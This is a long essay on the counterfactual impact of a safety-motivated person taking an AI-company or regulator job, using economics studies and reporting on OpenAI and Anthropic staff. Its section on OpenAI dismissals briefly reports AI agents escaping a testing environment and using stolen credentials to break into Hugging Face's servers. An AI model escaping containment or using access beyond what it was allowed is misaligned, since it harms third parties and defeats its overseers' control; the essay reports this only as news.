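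According to the draft, students working for the candidate they preferred finished 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 finished by students working for the opponent. About a third of the students working for the opponent did no letters. Among students who did some work, working for the preferred candidate raised output by only 19%. The 19% figure seems the better guide to a job, because someone who refused to do the work would not stay in the post for long.

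Piece rates closed much of the gap between matched and mismatched students. Matched students produced more than twice as much as mismatched ones without piece rates, and 41% more with them. Carpenter and Gong also found that matched students produced roughly a quarter more than students who did not care strongly about either candidate, while mismatched students produced 43% less.

The neutral students resemble the usual replacement at an AI company, who is more likely to be indifferent to catastrophic risk than in favour of it. If believing in the work raises output by a quarter, an indifferent person produces four-fifths as much as an equally able believer. In the base example, this would lower the replacement's competence from 0.9 to 0.72 and raise the candidate's impact from 5.35 points to 6.88. The whole increase comes from the competence gap, because the students could not choose the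 content of the letters. The increase is probably too large for a frontier AI company, where high pay and the threat of losing it provide much of the motivation that belief provides elsewhere.

Agreement with the particular cause may matter less than the experiment suggests. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* describes laboratory experiments in which a worker's effort produced a donation to a charity of her choice, a donation to a charity someone else chose, or no donation. Both kinds of donation raised effort. A replacement who joined an AI company because she hopes it will help cure diseases could work just as hard on its safety tests as someone who fears a catastrophe.

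### Officials whose party has lost

A fifteen-minute envelope task is very different from a career. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied people in their ordinary jobs. They matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and identified more than 15,000 procurement officers, who together handled about 1.08 million contracts for services and works. When the presidency changes parties, a Democratic or Republican officer goes from working under her own party to working under the other, or the reverse. Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer with herself before and after the change, which held her skill constant.

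Officers under a president of the other party let costs run over by an extra 1% or so of a contract's initial value, which is about 6% more than the average overrun of 18.6%. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that misaligned officers had been given harder contracts. In staff surveys, federal employees reported putting in more effort and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. The researchers call this a morale effect.

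For contracts of $25,000 or more, where officers' own choices probably count for more, the effect was 1.8% of the contract's value. For smaller contracts it was 0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with motives mattering in proportion to discretion, but large contracts also overrun more in general. As a share of the usual overrun for contracts of the same size, the effect was about 6% for large contracts and 3% for small ones, a smaller relative difference.

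Of all these studies, this one comes closest to changing a person's motivation without changing her ability, and it found a modest effect, far smaller than the differences between executives in *Managing with Style*. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the officers were making purchases for purposes others had set, so low morale could do little except make them less careful. The executives were deciding what to do. For an AI job, this suggests that how hard the two candidates would work makes only a small difference, and that any large difference would come from what they would choose to work on.

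The finding can also count against concerned candidates, since the candidate herself may be the one whose priorities differ from the leadership's. Someone who joins a government AI office to prevent catastrophes may find that a new minister wants it to promote the national industry. The replacement, who never had a strong preference between the two goals, would work as before. If disappointment reduces the candidate's output by a tenth, her impact in the base example drops from 5.35 points to 4.05.

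### Do the most caring applicants do the most good?

In 2010 the government of Zambia was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 remote communities, and worried that offering a career would attract people who cared less about their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) turned the recruitment drive into an experiment, reported in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* The recruitment posters read "Want to serve your community?" in some districts and advertised skills and a career boost in others. All the recruits then received the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so that later differences between the groups would come from who had applied and not from what they hoped to gain.

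The career posters attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, as the government had feared. But the selection panels usually chose the most able applicants, who were equally prosocial under both posters. The people hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

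Ashraf and colleagues explain this by arguing that a talented person has better-paid options, so if she still applies to be a village health worker, she probably cares about the work. The same reasoning applies to a government AI post that pays far less than industry. It doesn't hold for a frontier company whose salaries beat most of the alternatives, because a talented person could apply there for the money without caring about safety.

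The two groups of recruits were equally prosocial, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much caring improves performance. It does show that an appeal to service attracted more prosocial applicants but led to worse results for the people the programme was meant to help. A candidate who would displace a more capable but apparently more ambitious rival should take this seriously, at least for the part of the job that the employer directs.

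### When concern makes decisions worse

Prendergast (2007) argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* that caring about the work can do harm, depending on what the official decides and for whom. In the cases discussed so far, it either improved the person's performance or had no effect on it.

In his model, an official has to choose between two treatments for a client, such as investigating a taxpayer or leaving her alone. Finding out which is right takes effort that nobody else can see. The official also cares about the client to some degree, and may feel hostile. In the 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, β₁ is the client's gain from getting the first treatment when it is right for her, compared with the second. β₀ is her gain from getting the second treatment when that one is right, compared with the first. The two situations are equally likely, so before anyone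 checks the decision, a rise in accuracy is worth this much to the client per unit:

(β₁ + β₀) / 2

A patient who may need heart surgery wants it only if she is ill enough, so she gains from a correct decision either way. A doctor who cares about her has an extra reason to get the diagnosis right, so the hospital gains from staff who are biased towards its patients. Suppose, though, that an honest taxpayer gains 1 when the tax office correctly leaves her alone, and a cheat loses 3 when it correctly investigates him. With equal numbers of each, the average is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so taxpayers as a group would prefer a careless inspector. An inspector who sympathises with them has a reason not to look too closely, and one who dislikes them has a reason to look harder, so the tax office gains from staff who are biased against taxpayers.

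When clients can get mistakes against them reversed by complaining, an agency has a further reason to hire officials who are hostile to them. In Prendergast's example of a shop, a customer protests if the assistant gives her too little change but keeps quiet if he gives her too much, so she gains from his carelessness.

The model has nothing to do with AI, but a government evaluator who checks whether a company's AI system is safe to release is in much the same position as the tax inspector. The company usually wants approval and would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. It will complain loudly about a false alarm, but if the evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous system, the people at risk won't know they have reason to complain. On this reasoning, the agency does better with an evaluator who is somewhat opposed to the company, as a person with strong safety motivation may well be. She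 would keep looking for problems after an indifferent colleague had stopped.

But the argument reverses if the evaluator's concern becomes an objection to releases in general. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and any evaluator values blocking a dangerous model at 10. A moderately concerned evaluator values clearing a safe model at 1, so a unit of extra accuracy is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to her, and she tests carefully. A second evaluator believes that every new model speeds up a dangerous race, so she values clearing even a safe one at −2. To her, a unit of extra accuracy is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. A careful test would mostly clear models she would rather hold back, so she has a reason to test badly, but bad tests also let through some of the dangerous models she most fears.

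These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the second evaluator valued blocking a dangerous model at more than 18, she would again have good reason to test carefully. So her work suffers because she cares so much about slowing everything down that she loses interest in which models are dangerous, not because she fears catastrophe. This loss of interest lowers g₁ in the formula. If g₁ fell from 20 points per unit of the candidate's free work to 12, her impact in the base example would fall from 5.35 to 2.95, even though she cares more about the risk than before.

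An agency can't rely on self-selection to bring it the applicants it wants. In Prendergast's model, the job most attracts people with strong feelings in either direction, while moderates go elsewhere, so the agency can end up with both the officials it most wants and those it least wants. A candidate for a job at an AI regulator should therefore allow for the possibility that the runner-up wants to weaken the rules, which would make g₂ negative, or doesn't care about them.

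Prendergast assumes that officials honestly report whatever they find. Real evaluators can slant their reports, and a very worried one may describe an ambiguous result as alarming. Voss and Lingens, in *What's the damage?*, study this problem for environmental regulators who care more about the environment than their government does. The government's best contract rewards such an official for truthfully reporting that the damage is low, because that is the finding she is reluctant to report. They also find that officials have more influence over policy when the damage is more uncertain. The damage from advanced AI is very uncertain, so an evaluator's leanings may have a large effect on policy, good or bad.

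Few AI companies pay anyone a bonus for good news about safety that turns out to be true, and most executives will instead discount the reports of someone they think always sounds worried, which reduces that person's discretion. If the head of evaluations' share in how the company hears its test results fell from 0.8 to 0.4, her overall discretion would drop from 0.54 to 0.46 and her counterfactual impact from 8.83 points to 7.67, even if her warnings were correct.

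## Who would be hired instead, and what they would care about

The base example assumed that the candidate knew about her rival, who was slightly less productive and whose free work was worth 5 points a unit, compared with 20 for hers. Few applicants know that much about the runner-up, but they can list what might happen if they turned the offer down, give each outcome a probability and take the weighted average.

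### Several possible replacements

Suppose the candidate thinks there is a 70% chance that the next person in line is as concerned as she is, with equally good judgment, and a 30% chance that this person is indifferent. Her impact is 1.3 points in the first case and 5.35 in the second, so her expected impact is:

0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 5.35 = 2.515

That is about 2.5 points, less than half the original figure. If she had considered only the most likely rival, she would have gotten 1.3, which is too low. Every ten percentage points of probability she moves from "indifferent" to "equally concerned" lowers the result by about 0.4 points. If her best alternative is worth 3 points, the job is better only when the chance of an equally concerned replacement is below 58%.

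The employer might also leave the post empty for a while, or close it and give the duties to another team. If the points in the example cover two years of work, a six-month vacancy loses a quarter of what the eventual replacement would have done. If the post closes, suppose other staff run the tests the company's policy requires, about as well as the replacement would have, but nobody does the work the holder would have chosen for herself. That leaves 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 points. The next table gives each of these outcomes a 10% chance and divides the remaining 80% in the earlier 70:30 ratio.

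| If the candidate declines | Probability | Value without her | Her impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally concerned person takes the post | 56% | 11.70 | 1.30 |
| An indifferent person takes the post | 24% | 7.65 | 5.35 |
| The post is empty for six months, then one or the other takes it | 10% | 7.86 | 5.14 |
| The post closes and other staff run the required tests | 10% | 6.30 | 6.70 |

Her expected impact rises to 3.2 points, just enough to beat the alternative. The increase occurs because the work in the example does good, so leaving the job vacant is a loss. If the employer directs harmful work, a vacancy can be the best outcome on the list.

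She should count a closure only if her refusal would cause it. If the company will merge the team next spring regardless of who is in it, the merger will cut short her own work as well as the replacement's.

### Clues from the post itself

An advert gives some idea of who will apply. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe dangers from its models. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that the post paid $555,000 a year plus equity. At that salary, an application is little evidence of a person's motives. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the job would be stressful, and he invited applications from people who wanted to keep dangerous cyber and biological capabilities away from attackers and to make self-improving systems safe to run. That description would appeal to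 someone who fears a catastrophe.

Rogelberg also lists users' mental health among the harms the new head would work on, at a time when OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits. An applicant might care a great deal about vulnerable users and use most of her discretion to help them. Her g₂ would be low in an estimate of catastrophic risk, though it would be unfair to call her indifferent.

It also helps to look up where past holders of the post came from, what they published, what they did next and how long the post stayed empty after they left. If the last three had all worked on loss of control, the next hire probably will have too, unless the employer has changed its mind about what the post is for.

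The candidate may know some of the other finalists, since the field is small, but who would be hired instead of her also depends on the hiring manager's preferences. Suppose there are five other finalists, three concerned about safety and two indifferent. If the manager ignores concern, the chance of a concerned replacement is 60%. If pressure to ship on time makes him twice as likely to choose each indifferent finalist as each concerned one, the chance falls to 3/7, or 43%. If he prefers concerned people by the same margin, it rises to 75%. The candidate can get some idea of his preferences by asking what he valued in the last person who held the job, or what earned high marks in the trial task.

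### The case that rivals share her values

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* discusses what a person still adds if the next-best candidate would care about the same things. She might take a job that nobody else can or will do, perhaps because the pay is poor or because she already has a security clearance when a crisis begins. She might do the job better. A fundraiser who brings in $1 million when the runner-up would have brought in $800,000 adds $200,000, but a small difference in skill can also decide whether a large donor gives anything at all. A person who takes the job also frees the runner-up for other work, and she may have ideas that the runner-up would not have had.

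The essay gives the example of a civil servant working on pandemic prevention who suggests that the strategy should cover laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks. Her colleagues agree at once because they share her goal, but none of them had thought of the idea. So a replacement can share all of the candidate's motives and still have a lower g in the formula. If an equally concerned runner-up would have missed a few good ideas, making the runner-up's free work worth 17 points a unit instead of 20, the candidate's impact would be 2.1 points instead of 1.3.

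The essay gives no evidence that other applicants share a candidate's values, but on a dedicated safety team they probably do, because people who don't worry about AI seldom apply and the interviewers will probably ask about the subject.

Self-selection can be very strong. A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Applicants to a safety team are also self-selected.

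### What AI researchers think of the risk

Many jobs that affect catastrophic risk are outside safety teams. A company may hire from the whole field for a post in security, product policy or model training, in which case surveys of the field are a better guide to the replacement.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues found that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. People who hold the majority view can still want strict precautions, as most people who approve of air travel do.

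The share of experts who appear concerned about catastrophic risks depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of experts thought researchers should be concerned about these risks, but 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned evidently commits a person to very little.

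Field's results also differ by occupation. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the industry group was the least inclined of the three to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. These averages come from small groups, with roughly ten safety researchers and eighteen people in industry. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and he found most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme. The gap between the safety researchers and the others is wide enough to take seriously, but the gap between academia and industry may be due to chance.

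Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is consistent with the 3% from 2024, because someone can want a slowdown to protect jobs or democracy. But a candidate who relied on the 2024 figures alone would probably underestimate how worried her rivals are now.

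For a safety team, a 70% chance that the replacement would be equally concerned about safety seems reasonable and may be too low. For a general engineering job, 30% or 40% seems more plausible. Both figures are guesses, since none of these surveys measured what people would give up at work to make AI safer.

### Signing a letter and giving something up

Most of the evidence about the staff of AI companies concerns what they say, and not what they would do or give up.

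In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. By September the statement had roughly 1,400 signatures, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

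The share of employees who signed differed between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Andrew Trask's count from 28 July, which takes employee totals from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Judging by these shares, a replacement at Anthropic is probably more likely to be concerned than one at OpenAI. But the shares are a poor measure of how many people at either company are concerned, because the employee figures include sales and office staff, the count was early, and many who agreed with the statement may not have signed it. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, as thezvi points out, so the table may understate concern among the people who compete to lead a team.

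Most of them also gave up little by signing. The statement calls for preparation rather than a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their employer. Still, 267 of the 1,134 entries are anonymous in the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, which the user akrolsmir posted on 28 July 2026.

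Private doubts seem to go further than the statement. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

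The report is strong evidence that worry is common in both companies, but it isn't a survey. People who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The report also can't show how many worried employees would act on their concerns, and presumably most of them still work on the models.

Jacob Coxon did act. He is on the July list as an Anthropic employee, and he resigned in September. TechSpot quotes his view that many people at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understand them well but believe they must race because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, a candidate for a job at Anthropic who opposes the race might lose it to someone just as frightened who would use the job to help the company stay ahead. Whether that lowers g₂ depends on whether racing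 is a mistake, and well-informed people disagree about that.

A candidate who knows something about a likely rival can calculate how much that information should change her estimate of her own impact. Suppose she starts with even odds that the rival has safety motivation, which makes her expected impact about 3.3 points. She then learns that the rival signed the July statement. If people with safety motivation were twice as likely to sign as people without it, the odds become 2 to 1, the probability rises to 67% and her expected impact falls to 2.65. If she learns instead that the rival once gave up a good job over safety, and people with safety motivation are ten times as likely to do that, the odds become 10 to 1, the probability rises to 91% and her expected impact falls to 1.7.

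She can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Suppose half of Anthropic's staff have safety motivation, and 13% of them signed, compared with 6.5% of the rest. The combined rate matches the overall rate in the table. Learning that an employee did not sign would then lower the probability that they have safety motivation only from 50% to 48%.

### When OpenAI's safety posts fell vacant

OpenAI has had to replace the heads of its safety teams several times since 2024, and the outcomes differed between two of its senior posts.

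In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a role in AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, but by April 2025 he had left it for hands-on work on healthcare. OpenAI divided the preparedness work among several teams instead of naming a successor, and put an internal committee in charge of governance. It did not advertise for a new head until December, and it filled the post in February 2026. The work therefore continued for most of a year with nobody in the job, which is roughly the situation in the last row of the first table.

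The new head was Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, he accepted that AI could bring major benefits but wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He added that there was a lot to do and little time to do it.

If another finalist had been offered the job in January, the salary and OpenAI's commercial pressures might have led her to expect that anyone hired in her place would be indifferent to safety. If Scandinaro was next in line, she would have been wrong, at least judging by the concern he expressed. But moving from one well-paid safety job to another is not much of a sacrifice, so his appointment is better evidence of his views than of what he would give up for them.

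Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". If he wasn't just being polite, the runner-up was much weaker, and Scandinaro's counterfactual impact was large. But the remark doesn't show whether the runner-up was less skilled, less concerned about safety, or weaker in some other way, such as being less willing to work with Altman on the changes he wanted across the company.

When Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI, the company changed his post as well as the person holding it. He joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His work included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that he was leaving and that its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, under the new title of vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).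 It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Reporters differed on whether Heidecke's post still existed. Jackson Chen wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. Stan wrote that Saachi Jain had become interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. If Stan's account is right, the post still exists but has a research leader above it.

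The new structure could reduce the discretion of anyone who holds the post. Suppose Heidecke's successor starts with the discretion of 0.54 calculated earlier for a head of evaluations, and the new reporting line lowers it to 0.4. Her impact compared with an indifferent replacement would fall from 8.83 points to 6.8. Compared with an equally concerned replacement, it would fall only from 1.54 to 1.4. The merger could instead increase her discretion if working more closely with researchers lets the head of safety influence a model before it is finished. A candidate would need to ask who now settles disagreements between the two sides.

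Jain and Mark Chen, the chief research officer who told staff about the merger, both signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month, but this does not show whether either would delay a profitable release.

OpenAI lost four heads of safety teams: Madry, Candela, Weng and Heidecke. Two had a named successor in the same year. One departure was followed by a long gap, and one by an interim appointment and a merger. Four cases at one company aren't enough to estimate a probability, but they suggest that 20% is not too high for a vacancy or a closed post. Doubling it to 40%, while keeping the other outcomes in the table in the same proportions, would raise the candidate's expected impact from 3.2 to 3.9 points.

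The doubled figure suits someone who already holds such a post and is thinking of leaving, because her departure gives the company a chance to reorganise. A candidate with an offer should give less weight to the possibility that the post will close, because the company has just spent months looking for someone and, if she declines, will most likely make an offer to the next candidate on its list.

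### What the runner-up does instead

The impact of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does instead. If OpenAI had chosen somebody else, for example, Scandinaro might well have carried on with safety work at Anthropic.

The essay on career choice that discounts for differing priorities was written with donors in mind. It notes that if replaceability ended with the first hire, every altruist should earn a high salary and donate it, and nobody would be left to work out where the money should go. Counting the whole chain of displacements avoids that conclusion. The chain may end with somebody filling a post that would have stayed empty or starting to donate, and that last step may be worth the most.

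However, priorities diverge along the chain, so much of the good a person does by taking a competitive job may serve other people's aims. The author concludes that it is better to take a job where the large gains come early in the chain, such as one that would otherwise stay empty. If the other applicants have very different priorities, it may even be better to let one of them take the job.

For an AI job, it makes sense to follow the chain for only one step. A candidate can reasonably guess what the runner-up will do next. Working out who would then fill Scandinaro's old job at Anthropic, and what that person would have done otherwise, would require more guesses, each depending on the one before.

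Suppose a runner-up who is equally concerned about safety adds 3 points in their next job, and an indifferent one adds nothing. The 3 points should include only what the runner-up adds beyond what somebody else would have done in that job.

| Replacement | Candidate's impact in the post | Added elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally concerned | 1.30 | 3 | 4.30 |
| Indifferent | 5.35 | 0 | 5.35 |

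Displacing the indifferent person is still better, but by 1.05 points instead of 4.05. With the original 70% chance of a concerned replacement, the candidate's expected total is 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 from the post alone. To compare this with her alternative job, she also has to count what the person she would displace there would do next.

An unconcerned engineer who fails to get a job testing models may take one making models more capable. If that work does more than 1.05 points of harm, the candidate would do more good by displacing the concerned runner-up instead. The same is true if the concerned runner-up's next job adds more than 4.05 points.

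The amount of discretion in a job can also reverse the order. At a discretion of 0.18, the figure for the junior engineer who tests models, the candidate's total is 4.18 points if she displaces a concerned person and 3.61 if she displaces an indifferent one. She can do little in the job that an indifferent person would not do, while the concerned person she displaces may find work with more discretion. With these numbers, the two totals are equal when discretion is about 0.22. This also explains why the essay can recommend leaving a job to someone with different priorities. That advice is mainly about jobs at charities that serve many causes, where an employee has little scope to favour her own.

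## Whether safety motivation survives in the job

The estimates so far assume that the candidate cares as much about catastrophic risk in her fourth year as on her first day. In the base example, motivation accounts for 4.5 of her 5.35 points, which she adds only while she still has the job, keeps the aims she arrived with and acts on them.

The motivation gap can therefore close in three ways. Her aims may change over time in a way she would not have endorsed beforehand, which is called value drift. She may keep her aims but stop acting on them because she loses too much each time she tries. Or she may leave, either by choice or because the company (or, in government, a new minister) removes her.

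Drift and holding back can look the same from outside. Suppose the engineer who tests AI models ran nine extra tests per ability in her first year and runs none in her third. She may have come to think the extra tests are pointless, or she may still think they matter but be tired of arguing about the delay. If she is only tired, she knows what she is giving up and can start again when something serious comes up, whereas if her aims have drifted, she sees no problem to fix.

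People who resign over safety write letters and essays about it, but those whose concern for safety gradually fades have nothing to announce, because the change feels to them like learning how the industry works. First-hand accounts therefore provide much more evidence about resignations than about this gradual change.

### Pay, colleagues, promotion and standing

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in stages. If a grant of $1.6 million vests evenly over four years, an engineer who leaves after eighteen months gives up $1 million. 80,000 Hours warns that pay at frontier companies often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some stay longer than they think they should. These incentives are usually called "golden handcuffs". An engineer who stays for the money could still run all nine extra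 tests. The conflict is greater for someone who evaluates the company's models, since finding that a model is unsafe may reduce the value of her own shares.

Joe Carlsmith considered this problem when he announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, which he wrote in his own name but showed to Anthropic's communications staff first, he said he planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. He admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, since someone who helps to shape Claude could take the obvious precaution of not having huge sums to lose if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith's plan makes it easier for him to leave, but it does less to protect his judgment, because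 he would still stand to lose the money.

Colleagues can change a person's aims without money being involved. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against frontier companies for this reason. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but a smaller change could matter a lot. A new hire at Anthropic could stay as worried as ever and still adopt the view, which Jacob Coxon found common there, that the company has to race. If that view is mistaken, her free work becomes less valuable.

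Promotion can reduce the number of concerned people in charge without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of the junior staff are concerned about catastrophic risk, and managers who value shipping on time are twice as likely to promote an unconcerned person as a concerned one. Only a third of the people at the next level are then concerned, and a fifth at the level above that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. However, senior staff at the AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on the pace of AI at a higher rate than junior staff, which would be surprising if promotion selected strongly against concern. A concerned candidate who misses promotion keeps her aims, but her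 discretion stays at the junior engineer's 0.18 instead of rising to the 0.54 of a head of evaluations.

A head of evaluations has a different problem, because executives will listen to only so many objections. Suppose she can oppose two of the year's six launches before executives begin to discount her views. If one of the six is dangerous and she can't tell which, she has a one-in-three chance of opposing it. She could save her objections for a clear case, but the dangerous model may look no worse than the others until after its release. After a few years of holding back, she may not know whether she is still waiting for a clear case or has stopped looking for one.

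### Do companies absorb concerned staff?

Joe Rogero, who tells software engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, argues that such companies absorb the concerned people they hire. He thinks the pressure to build more capable AI distorts what employees think, do and say, and distorts their choice of research even more. Companies can use much safety research to improve the next model or justify releasing it, and they favour this kind. A concerned researcher can end up doing it while believing it is the work she came to do.

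Rogero also doubts that insiders can steer a company. A concerned employee would have to win an influential position, avoid adopting the company's interests as her own, push the company to act against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. If she had a 70% chance at each step, given success at the ones before, her chance of completing all four would be about 24%.

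This is a strong argument against joining a company to turn the whole of it around, but the motivation gap in the base example requires much less. An engineer without an influential position can still spend her free afternoons on tests nobody asked for, if her manager tolerates it and she has the will to keep going. Rogero's point about the choice of research is harder to answer. If the company's incentives gradually steer her free work towards what the replacement would have done anyway, its value falls from 20 points a unit to 5, even if her view of the danger hasn't changed.

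He gives little evidence of how often this happens. He cites the experience of Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the departures of many other safety-focused people from that company. But those who left in protest are poor evidence of absorption, because the company evidently didn't absorb them.

80,000 Hours adds that colleagues may change a person's mind with good arguments. This helps most when a candidate's judgment is doubtful. The earlier candidate had a 25% chance that her free work would be harmful, at −10 points a unit. If better-informed colleagues talked her out of the harmful plan half the time, and she did ordinary work worth 5 points a unit instead, her expected impact would rise from 5.35 to 5.91.

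Before she starts, she can write down what evidence would change her mind and what would make her resign. This would make it easier to tell later whether evidence persuaded her or her views just drifted. She could give a copy to a friend who owns no shares in the company. If she later changes her mind for a reason the friend also finds convincing, she has probably learned something. The test is imperfect because the best reasons may be confidential.

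80,000 Hours suggests that concerned employees can also influence the company by becoming part of its "conscience", especially if it is small, and helping to build a culture that takes safety seriously. It adds that this often makes no difference or may backfire, and that it shouldn't be a big reason to take the job. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that around the start of October OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. Somebody had to design and run those tests and report the failure, so safety staff can clearly matter. It is less clear whether their motives mattered, because an indifferent employee who followed a good specification might have reported the same failure.

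### Three dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

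The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further detail.

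In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

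Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not fully side with either account. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), relays his view that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that whether such a drastic step was justified depends crucially on the kind of information involved. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what kind it was.

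If OpenAI's account of the case is accurate, a candidate can keep her risk of dismissal low by following the rules on sensitive information. If the researchers' account is accurate, safety motivation itself makes dismissal more likely, especially in jobs that involve talking to outside evaluators, because a motivated person will want to tell them more.

The dismissals may also have affected people who kept their jobs. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. The three could no longer observe this from inside the company, and they had reason to be angry with it. But if fear led a remaining engineer to replace a third of her self-directed safety work with what an indifferent person would have done, her motivation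 gap would fall from 4.5 points to 3, even though her aims had not changed.

David Robinson's resignation became public between the first reports of the dismissals and the letter. He explained it in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its preparedness framework (its policy on severe dangers from its models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, whereas OpenAI released systems and strengthened the safeguards when problems appeared. He argued, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that this approach guarantees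 periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Nobody has reported a link between his resignation and the dismissals.

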